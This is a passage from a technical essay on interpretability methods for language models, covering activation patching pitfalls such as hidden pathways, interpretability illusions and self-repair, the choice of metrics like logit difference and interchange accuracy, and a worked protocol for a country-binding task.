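An intervention can also distort the computation without such obvious damage. Zhang and Nanda suspect that Gaussian noise does this. They compared corrupting prompts with noise three times as large as the spread of the token embeddings with replacing a word. In their factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring feed-forward layers peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise, but not when they replaced the subject. The largest effect was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

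They then looked at the name movers, the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output in the IOI task. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" only swapped the roles of the two names. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the names (0.26 and 0.21). This split is weak evidence of abnormal behaviour, because noise on the repeated name hides which name occurs twice, and a model that had lost only that information would also attend to both names about equally.

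Head 0.10 provides better evidence. On clean prompts, it helps the model by attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling that the name is a repeat. Under noise, restoring its clean output seemed to make the model worse, as measured by probability, KL divergence and, to a lesser degree, logit difference. This never happened when names were replaced instead. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared under noise, perhaps because the earliest layers take the noisy embeddings as direct input. They call the evidence tentative and don't dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing words gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

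Mean-difference interventions can also produce unnatural activations, though the problem is milder. They avoid the unnatural blends that mean ablation can insert, but they move every activation by the same vector, so the shifted group matches a natural one only if both have the same spread around their means. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated Feng and Steinhardt's edit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the edited activations with natural ones from the position that the edit should imitate, using the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. The edited activations were further from the natural ones than two natural sets were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't make a method or its conclusions wrong. For instance,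 the unnatural part is harmless to most claims if later layers multiply it by zero.

It does matter when it switches on a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network computes three neurons from an activation (*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₄) and adds them up:

$$n_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75a_1 + 0.25a_2 + 0.5a_4 - 0.5),$$
$$n_2 = \max(0,\ a_2 - 0.5), \qquad n_3 = \max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4).$$

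A positive total means class A, and a total of zero means class B. Each class has two natural activations. The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to the B activations should move them into class A.

| Activation | Neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
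| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifts change the answer to A, so accuracy is perfect and the continuous score moves in the predicted direction. But the shift in case 1 works only through the third neuron, which never fires on a natural activation, so it doesn't show how the network normally produces the answer A.

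As a control, Grant and colleagues move each shifted activation to the nearest blend of natural A activations. The total then returns to zero, which they take to confirm that the effect came from leaving the natural range. But the control is too strict in this example. For both shifted activations, the nearest blend is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of class A, and the network classifies that mean as B. The control therefore also rejects the shift in case 2, which used only the first neuron and gave it a value that occurs naturally.

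### Detecting a hidden pathway

Nobody knows which successful interventions in a real model relied on a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They added units that stay off unless their input exceeds the highest value on any test prompt. The models therefore answered the test prompts as before, but an intervention could switch the units on. If the changed answer reverted when Liu and Chen disabled the units, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

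An edited activation's distance from natural ones, the obvious warning sign, did not reveal false successes. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", the chance that a false success was farther from the nearest natural activation than a genuine one was 0.21 to 0.46, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The false successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because a planted pathway lets a small shift change the decision, while genuine successes often need larger shifts.

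A control further downstream worked better. After the intervention, Liu and Chen kept each later feed-forward neuron's activation within its range in natural runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. The scores were 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways drove individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

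In models without planted pathways, at most 0.2% of successful mean-difference interventions lost more than a typical natural logit difference under this control. Liu and Chen found that this threshold caught 80–94% of the false successes that drove individual neurons out of range but at most 2.6% of those that relied on unusual combinations, so the low rate is only partly reassuring. The test covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, and each intervention edited one layer at one token position. Feng and Steinhardt's swap edits every layer at once, so the low rate may not apply to it.

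### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Hidden pathways are a greater risk when an algorithm searches for the direction to edit. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion and explain it with a network of three hidden units. The input *x* produces the hidden activation (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0.

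Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in information from a run on 5. Replacing the third unit changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Now suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along **v** is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), so the output is again 5:

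$$0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The patch moved information about the input from the disconnected unit into the dormant unit, which passed it to the output. Both patches produce the same output, so no score based on the output can distinguish them.

To detect this in a feed-forward layer, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into two perpendicular parts. The layer's output weights map the null part to zero, and the row part is the rest. In GPT-2 small, those weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. If the direction carries the signal, patching its row part alone should work about as well as patching the whole direction. They applied this test to the direction in feed-forward layer 8 that, when patched, removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name. They made a similar split for a direction in the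 residual stream.

| What the patch replaces | Fractional logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in feed-forward layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The feed-forward direction lost most of its effect without its null part, even though the null part did nothing by itself, whereas the residual stream direction kept most of its effect. This contrast is clearer in the logit measure than in interchange accuracy, which was already so low for the feed-forward direction that it could not fall much further.

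Wu and colleagues reply that this test would also reject directions that Makelov and colleagues accept. They apply it to the third unit of the toy network, which is supposed to be the faithful one. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the row part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching 5 into 1 along this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect.

This calculation uses the row part at its reduced length. If we stretch it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally does, it has the full effect. The illusory direction's row part then has the full effect too, because every row part in this network points along (0, 2, 1). At its reduced length, the illusory direction's row part keeps 40% of the effect, twice as much as the faithful direction's. Either way, we can't use the test to identify the faithful direction in this network, which supports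 the objection.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. They argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the activations of a feed-forward layer with those of the residual stream. Their comparison with the whole layer is also harder to dismiss than the row test, because replacing the layer's entire activation, including the suspect direction, did not weaken the model's preference for the right name.

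Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% interchange accuracy as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 itself does the task with 91.6% accuracy and their own searches in another model reached about 85%. On that reading, there is no illusion to explain. But the reading relies on accuracy, and the direction did change the logit difference.

Liu and Chen's experiments partly support both sides. When they ran a gradient search of this kind on the pronoun task in models with planted pathways that drove neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes came mainly from those pathways. An optimiser will therefore use such a pathway if one exists, and high interchange accuracy doesn't rule this out. They also searched unmodified models, excluding the strongest principal component and the direction an earlier search had found. In Pythia-6.9B the search still succeeded on 24–33% of examples,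 and none of its 2,232 successes showed signs of neurons out of range. This suggests that the genuine signal extends over several directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of such successes on subject–verb agreement showed those signs.

A mean difference is less prone to this problem because no algorithm optimises it for its effect on the output. In the three-unit network, if two groups of inputs have means that differ by *d*, their hidden means differ by (*d*, 0, *d*), so adding this difference does not change the dormant unit. A mean difference can still switch on a neuron in a later layer, as in the example with classes A and B.

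### Later components make up for the loss

Self-repair can also hide a real effect. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads compensate when the name mover heads are ablated.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured self-repair in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this increase protected the answer, the researchers ablated the name movers again and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by another 0.57, for a total of 0.85. Self-repair by these heads therefore hid about two thirds of the loss, close to the 70% that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

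Accuracy would make the name movers look even less important than the logit difference does. With the spread of logit differences estimated earlier for IOI, a mean of 2.57 implies an accuracy of 96%, and a mean of 2.29 implies 94%. With the backups frozen, accuracy would be about 88%. These figures are rough because the spread was estimated on different prompts.

Freezing requires knowing which heads to freeze. An ordinary ablation won't find a backup that does nothing until something else fails, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary heads. If *S* is the set of primary heads, *u* is a candidate and *z* with a subscript gives the logits after ablating the heads in the subscript, the candidate's score is

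$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

The function ℰ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the clean run. A backup should have a small effect in the intact model and a large one after the primary heads are removed.

The researchers ranked 141 heads by this score and compared the ranking with the eight known backups, using four replacement values. Each table entry is the chance that a known backup ranks above another head.

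| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth after removing the name movers | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

Growth scores much higher under every replacement value, and its scores vary less between them. But the method needs a list of primary heads to start from, and despite the high scores, its top choices aren't all known backups. With zero ablation, only four of the eight known backups are in the top eight, and six are in the top twenty.

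The researchers used two controls to test other explanations. General damage to the model might make many heads more important, so they removed other sets of three heads that did a similar amount of damage at similar depths. The score for finding the backups fell to 0.40. Holding the rescaling in layer normalisation fixed raised the score to 0.983, so the rescaling did not produce the signal.

The researchers also ranked heads by how much their direct contribution to the IOI logit difference changed. This ranking found the known backups slightly more reliably, with a score of 0.971, but its top eight repeatedly included head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers. Such a head normally lowers the correct name's logit, so it can contribute to self-repair just by lowering it less.

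### Components that work against the right answer

Heads like 10.7 also distort the scores of circuits. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 5 to the logit difference and its harmful heads subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit that contains all the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones has a logit difference of 5, so it recovers 143% of the model's performance. If the circuit also omits 30% of the helpful contribution, the two omissions cancel, so its logit difference is 3.5 and it scores 100% despite missing both.

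When accuracy is near its ceiling, it hides the problem. With the same spread as before, the model would be right about 99% of the time, and the circuit that scored 143% would be right almost 100% of the time. An experimenter looking only at accuracy would probably report that the circuit fully explains the behaviour.

A search that keeps whatever raises the logit difference will tend to drop the harmful heads, even though they are part of how the model works. Scoring the circuit by how far it is from the full model avoids rewarding this. KL divergence is one way to measure this, but it penalises an overshoot only lightly when the model is already confident. With two candidate answers and a full-model logit difference of 3.5, the KL divergence is 0.02 for a circuit with a logit difference of 5 and 0.05 for one with a logit difference of 2. The absolute gap between the circuit's logit difference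 and the model's is 1.5 in both cases.

A circuit's distance from the full model, when reported as a single average, can be small for the wrong reason. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how closely circuits reproduce the full model's loss of logit difference when the name movers are removed. Adding the eight heads whose effects grew most after the removal reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal, regardless of their effects before it, reduced the gap to 0.18. But these heads matched the known backups less well. Knocking them out along with the name movers gave a logit difference 1.71 away from the one produced by knocking out the known backups, compared with 0.99 for the heads chosen by growth.

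The most direct control is to ablate the components outside the circuit, individually or in small groups, and record the sign of each effect. If ablating a component raises the correct answer's score, a full account of the behaviour has to include that component.

### The controls in one place

| Control | Result that indicates a problem |
|---|---|
| Report the right answer's log probability, or accuracy over the whole vocabulary | The logit difference recovers but the right answer becomes less likely: the model is damaged |
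| Repeat the test with another corruption method or replacement value | The effect vanishes or changes sign: it may depend on unnatural activations |
| Add random vectors of the same length and, for binding, make both swaps | Random vectors do as much as the real edit, or a double swap fails to restore the answers: the edit may be causing general damage |
| Hold later neurons within their natural range | The new answer disappears: it may depend on a hidden pathway |
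| Patch the whole component, and the row part of the direction alone | Only the full direction has a large effect: it may be using a dormant pathway |
| Freeze later components at their outputs from the intact model | The effect of the ablation grows: self-repair was hiding it |
| Ablate components outside the circuit and record the sign of each effect | The right answer gains: the circuit omits something that works against it |

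## Which metric fits which question

A small change in the logits can support the claim that an attention head helps GPT-2 choose "Mary" over "John", because the claim is that the head pushes the output in one direction. It isn't enough to show that an activation stores which country is Bob's. That claim is a prediction about what the model will answer after an edit, so the answer itself has to change.

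### Searching for components

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching experiments. In an exploratory experiment, the researcher patches components one at a time, often across every layer and token position, to find which parts of the model are involved. In a confirmatory experiment, the researcher already has a proposed circuit and patches many components at once to check that it includes everything the task needs.

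The logit difference is the better metric for exploration, because most components contribute only part of the result. A researcher who tests GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads one at a time may find that no single head changes an answer, even though several produce it together. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15, where its logit overtook the last few competitors, and hardly moved elsewhere. Its probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. A researcher who looked at only one of these metrics could misidentify the decisive layer.

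They recommend computing several scores, since this takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and agreement between scores is stronger evidence than any one of them. Where the scores disagree, they trust the logit difference most. For confirmation, they expect a nearly yes-or-no result on which all metrics should agree, and they consider accuracy a good fit because it measures whether the model can get the question right. This is too optimistic when the claim is that a circuit reproduces the model, because a circuit can have near-perfect accuracy and still have a logit difference well above the full model's.

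The choice of prompts should also depend on the purpose of the experiment. For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using prompts that differ slightly from each other, which help show what each component tracks. To confirm a hypothesis, they suggest a broad set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions.

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability, but also consider KL divergence a reasonable choice for finding circuits. Their results show that a better metric can't make up for an unsuitable prompt. With every metric, they found at most one of the three name mover heads when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in IOI, but they found all three with almost every combination of metric and corruption method when they corrupted the first mentions of both names.

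They also recommend patching single layers before patching several together. On factual recall, restoring a window of 3, 5 or 10 feed-forward layers gave a peak effect 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They measured these effects in probability, which can exaggerate the excess because equal changes in logits produce unequal changes in probability. However, the excess was typically at least 20% across the metrics they tried, so the layers probably do interact.

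### Testing a predicted answer

The argument for measuring accuracy comes from causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. In this framework, an algorithm is a faithful summary of a model if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the algorithm's output as changing the corresponding activations has on the model's output. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework in a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods.

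In one example, the algorithm adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. If the researcher runs it on 17 + 25 but uses the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, it outputs 32 instead of 42. The model should therefore also output 32 when the researcher runs it on 17 + 25 and copies in the paired activations from a run on 30 + 47.

The algorithm predicts 32, so outputs of 42 and 37 both count against the pairing. Interchange accuracy records both as failures, but the logit difference between 32 and 42 could look encouraging even when the model answers 37. The algorithm also doesn't predict any particular logit for 32, so a partial shift towards 32 doesn't match its prediction or show how close the hypothesis is to being right.

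The strictness of interchange accuracy is a disadvantage when several components share a variable, as Makelov and colleagues pointed out. The logit difference can identify these components one at a time, and interchange accuracy can then test the algorithm with all of them paired to the variable. Much of the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues comes from using one intervention to judge both whether a component plays a part and whether it carries the whole variable.

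The benchmark's results show that a proposed variable can fail the test. Even with the best method and layer, interventions on the carry in Llama 3.1 8B matched the algorithm's output only 65% of the time. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success and suggest that the model may not have a carry variable.

They had more success with multiple-choice questions, for which their algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. To distinguish these steps, they used pairs of prompts that differ in both the position of the right option and the letters. Copying the position should make the model output the letter at that position in the original prompt, while copying the letter should make it output the other prompt's letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same method matched these predictions in 91% and 100% of cases, respectively, at its best layers. The method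 learns which directions to patch by maximising agreement with the algorithm, so a check for hidden pathways is still needed even when scores are high.

Mueller and colleagues leave out every example on which the model gets either prompt wrong. This makes a failed intervention easier to interpret, but the scores then describe only how the model succeeds.

For IOI, the benchmark uses mean squared error instead of interchange accuracy, because the hypothesis predicts a number. Its algorithm calculates the logit difference from the repeated name's identity and position, and the prediction is compared with the model's logit difference. The best method had errors of 2.08 for identity and 2.20 for position, which correspond to typical misses of about 1.5 logits. This is large compared with the average logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on their own IOI prompts. The benchmark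 therefore compares whatever the hypothesis predicts with what the model does, rather than favouring accuracy in general.

Calibrated accuracy is a better test than raw accuracy when the hypothesis is about which answer the activations encode and the model has a strong bias towards one position in the list, because raw accuracy can miss a reversed pairing.

### Reproducing the model

KL divergence is the natural score for testing whether a circuit can stand in for the full model, because it compares their whole output distributions. It also picks up differences that may not matter for the task, such as whether "the" or "a" is the more likely alternative to a name. A researcher who cares only about the choice between two names can instead compare the circuit's logit difference with the model's.

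Mueller and colleagues make this comparison in the part of their benchmark that scores circuits. They point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals, namely finding the components that help performance and finding every component that affects it, including harmful ones. They give each goal its own score:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

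*C<sub>k</sub>* is the circuit a method proposes when it can keep a share *k* of the model's edges, and *f* is the circuit's faithfulness, measured by logit difference with the fully ablated model as the baseline. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with *f*(*C<sub>k</sub>*), while the circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far *f*(*C<sub>k</sub>*) is from the full model's value of 1 in either direction, so a CMD of 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 143% because it omits harmful heads therefore raises the CPR, but it also raises the CMD because it is 0.43 above the full model.

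Integrating over sizes avoids choosing a single circuit size, but it gives large circuits most of the weight. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and join the points with straight lines. Circuits with at least half the edges therefore account for half of the integral, and those with at most 1% account for about a hundredth of it. A method that recovered nothing until it kept every edge would have a CMD of about 0.75. Random circuits also scored about 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2. For someone who needs a small circuit, faithfulness at that size is a more relevant measure.

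The replacement value also affects the score. On IOI in GPT-2, one search method had a CMD of 0.03 with activations from matched prompts and 0.29 with mean activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because the benchmark tests every circuit with matched prompts. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't show that mean activations are worse for other purposes.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a different score for each of several claims. In its main task, copying, the model receives five random tokens followed by a target, then ten other tokens, then the first five again, and has to output the target. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rarer ones for others, to test whether circuits with different edges work differently.

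They built the circuits using KL divergence, removing an edge when doing so changed the output distribution by less than a set threshold. They also used KL divergence to measure how closely each finished circuit matched the model. They measured each circuit's accuracy over the whole vocabulary to test whether it could do the task, and the accuracy of the rest of the model to test whether the circuit was necessary. The rest of the model had zero accuracy for 69 of the 75 circuits and at most 0.44% for the other six.

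KL divergence and accuracy give different information here. For the largest model, the circuit used to choose the threshold had a KL divergence of 0.50. If the full model gave the target nearly all the probability, a circuit with that divergence would give it about 61%, which is considerably less but still enough to make the target the top answer. The circuits from this model were right on about 88% of prompts.

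To follow the computation through the layers, the researchers applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, a technique called the logit lens, and plotted the target's probability. The edges shared by all conditions produced a curve with almost the same shape as the full circuit's, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. But correlation doesn't measure the curves' heights, and in the largest model the shared edges alone kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The curve is therefore evidence about when the answer emerges, not about whether the shared edges are enough to produce it.

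Finally, they used interchange accuracy to test whether the model represents common and rare tokens in the same way. They copied the last token's residual stream from one run into another and checked whether the output became the first run's target. In the four larger models, this worked at least 94% of the time at the best layer, and just as well between frequency groups as within them. In Pythia-410m, the best layer was the 23rd of 24. By then the residual stream probably contains a nearly finished answer, so the high score is limited evidence about how the model computed that answer.

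### From the first token to the answer users see

All these scores use the logits at a single position, but practical claims usually concern a complete answer. Even on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is only a letter, a chat model's most likely first letter can differ from the answer in its written reply. *Look at the Text* scored each model both ways on MMLU, a large exam-style test.

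| Chat model | Score from the written reply | Score from the first letter | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.6% | 53.2% | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.6% | 40.2% | 7.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1% | 34.9% | 8.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 50.8% | 30.2% | 20.6 |

These figures come from *Look at the Text* (2024) and describe models that are now old. The nearly equal scores for Mistral don't show that its first letter and written answer usually agree, since the two methods could be right on different questions. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the two answers directly and concludes that first-token scores heavily misrepresent what such models write. The problem is worst where a model is likely to refuse, because one letter will always rank highest even if the written answer would be a refusal.

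Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two reasons the first token can misrepresent a model's answer. The model may begin with a word such as "I", so the ranking of the letters describes a reply it wasn't going to give. Or it may begin with "A" as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C". They started each reply with a fixed phrase, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and scored the next token. Average accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points.

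A fixed opening can also change which answer the model prefers. In the same experiments, Gemma-7B's score on a test of moral decisions fell from 77.5% to 64.3% with a fixed opening. Experimenters who add an opening should therefore use it in every condition and compare a sample of the answers with free replies. The prompt in the capitals task ends with such an opening, "Bob lives in the city of".

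Top-1 accuracy can also misrepresent what users see when the model's output is sampled. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which examines how researchers measure misgendering by language models, analyses how often a score based on probabilities must disagree with one based on sampled text. The minimum depends on how much of the probability goes to the most likely token. For example, if a model gives "Paris" 60% and "Bangkok" 40%, top-1 accuracy always counts its answer as Paris, but 40% of users will see Bangkok.

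When an answer has several tokens, getting the first one right may not be enough. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied factual questions that models answer wrongly. They edited the final residual stream so that it supported the right answer's first token as strongly as it typically does when the model succeeds. In most of the models, this recovered the right first token for the majority of failures, but most of the complete answers were still wrong. They edited only the first step, so a first token such as "San" could still lead to the wrong city.

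To measure the probability of a particular long answer, the experimenter can supply its tokens one at a time and record the probability of each, a procedure called teacher forcing. *JET* (2026) scores candidate answers this way, using their full text instead of an option letter. The score measures how likely the model is to give that text immediately, but not whether it would start with something else.

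The first token is even less informative when the model writes out its reasoning. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions with each of their 20 most likely first tokens. For most models, the first token's probability fell steeply from the first choice to the twentieth, but final-answer accuracy changed little. The exception was a base model, whose accuracy fell from 70.0% to 55.3%. An intervention that changes the first token's logit by several units may therefore change how a solution opens but have little effect on the final answer.

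Patching can also have an effect that shows only in the final answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied activations from written solutions to school maths problems into runs in which the model answers directly. Activations from words such as verbs often led the model to write correct reasoning, sometimes even when the original solution was wrong. Activations from mathematical tokens more often led to text close to an answer, but rarely to a correct answer. A score that measured only an immediate shift towards a number could therefore rank the less useful activations higher.

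With written reasoning, the probability of a final answer *y* to a question *x* is an average over every possible reasoning text *r*:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r).$$

The probability that the model's final answer to a question is right can't be read from a single set of logits, so the practical way to estimate it is to sample many complete replies to that question, with and without the intervention, and calculate the share of right answers in each case. With enough samples, counting answers no longer hides small changes in the model's preference.

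### A protocol for the capitals task

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the order label determines which country a model assigns to each person. The context lists Alice with France, Bob with Thailand and Carol with Italy, and the intervention shifts the countries' labels cyclically, as in Feng and Steinhardt's test with three pairs. If the label does determine the country, the model should answer Rome for Alice, Paris for Bob and Bangkok for Carol. If the edit does nothing, the model should keep its original answers. If the edit only destroys the pairing, the model should give each city about a third of the time.

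The researcher needs three sets of contexts. The first, with perhaps 500 contexts, is for computing the means, and each country should appear equally often in each position. The second, with 100, is for choosing the layers and estimating the medians for calibration. The third, with 200, is for the final test and should not be used for those choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* likewise chooses its pruning thresholds on validation prompts and reports results on separate test prompts. If enough countries have single-token names and capitals, the researcher can also leave some out of the first set to test whether the difference vectors work for new countries.

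Before editing anything, the researcher should confirm that the model can do the task and that its first token is its answer. Ruscio and Thompson let the model write complete answers and require that, in at least 70% of the correct ones, the first token belongs to an accepted answer. Their main models reached at least 96%. Scoring a later token can help in tasks with looser formatting. *The First Token Knows* (2026) skips punctuation, spaces and openings such as "Answer" to find the first token with content.

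The researcher should next choose two scores and write them down. The main score here should be interchange accuracy with calibration, the share of questions on which the calibrated choice is the predicted city. The second should be the change in the logit difference (predicted city minus original city), which will register a partial effect. Choosing in advance matters because ten independent tests of an edit with no effect have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level. The researcher can still follow Heimersheim and Nanda's advice and compute other scores, but should report them as checks.

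The same test prompts then go through the controls:

- random vectors of the same length
- a difference between two means that has nothing to do with the order of the pairs
- moving the labels of both the names and the countries, which should restore the original answers.

The researcher should also record the total probability of the three cities in every condition, because this total would fall if the edit had damaged the model.

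Confidence intervals should reflect the number of contexts, not just the number of questions. With 200 contexts and three questions each, an accuracy of 80% would have a 95% interval of about ±3 percentage points if all 600 answers were independent. If the three answers in each context were always right or wrong together, it would be about ±5.5 points. Bootstrapping can account for this dependence by resampling whole contexts with replacement and recomputing the score a thousand times or more. Comparisons between conditions should use the same questions in both, so that differences in difficulty cancel.

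The means are estimated from one sample of contexts. Repeating the experiment with two or three new averaging sets would account for the resulting uncertainty, which resampling the test prompts does not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses three independent samples for each condition and finds that two circuits extracted from the same condition can share surprisingly few edges.

A study should also report how much the logit change varies across questions. If the predicted city gains an average of 6 logits relative to the original city, the edit may have moved every question by 6, or half of them by 12 and the rest not at all. The second result would suggest that the label controls the answer only in some contexts. The median, the middle half and the worst tenth of the changes would show this, as would separate results for the first, middle and last pairs.

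Readers can then interpret the two scores together. A score has "changed" if the interval for its change excludes zero. It is "unchanged" only if the interval is narrow enough to exclude any change that would matter, so a wide interval around zero is inconclusive. In the table, accuracy is the share of original answers that the model still gives, and the logit difference is the average over prompts.

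| Accuracy | Logit difference | Likely interpretation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The edit shifted the model's preferences far enough to change its answers. | Whether the new answers are the predicted ones, and whether the cities kept their total probability |
| Unchanged | Changed | The edit had a partial effect, changed only the model's confidence, or met a strong bias. | Calibrated accuracy, the scale of all the logits, and a larger or combined edit |
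| Changed | Unchanged | Close decisions flipped, shifts in opposite directions cancelled, or a third answer overtook both cities. | The change on each prompt and the logits of all the candidates |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The edit had no detectable effect on these prompts. | Whether later components compensated, and whether the edit changed the relevant information at all |

Suppose that, on a typical question about Alice, Paris leads Rome by 6 logits before the edit and by 1 after it. The model still answers "Paris", which puts the result in the second row. The edit removed most of the preference for Paris, so the label very likely carries information about the pairing. But if the label alone determined the answer, the model would have answered "Rome", so that hypothesis fails on this question. The remaining 1-logit lead may come from a position bias, which calibration would remove, or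 from something else the model stored about Alice and France, which the averaging would have removed from the difference vector.
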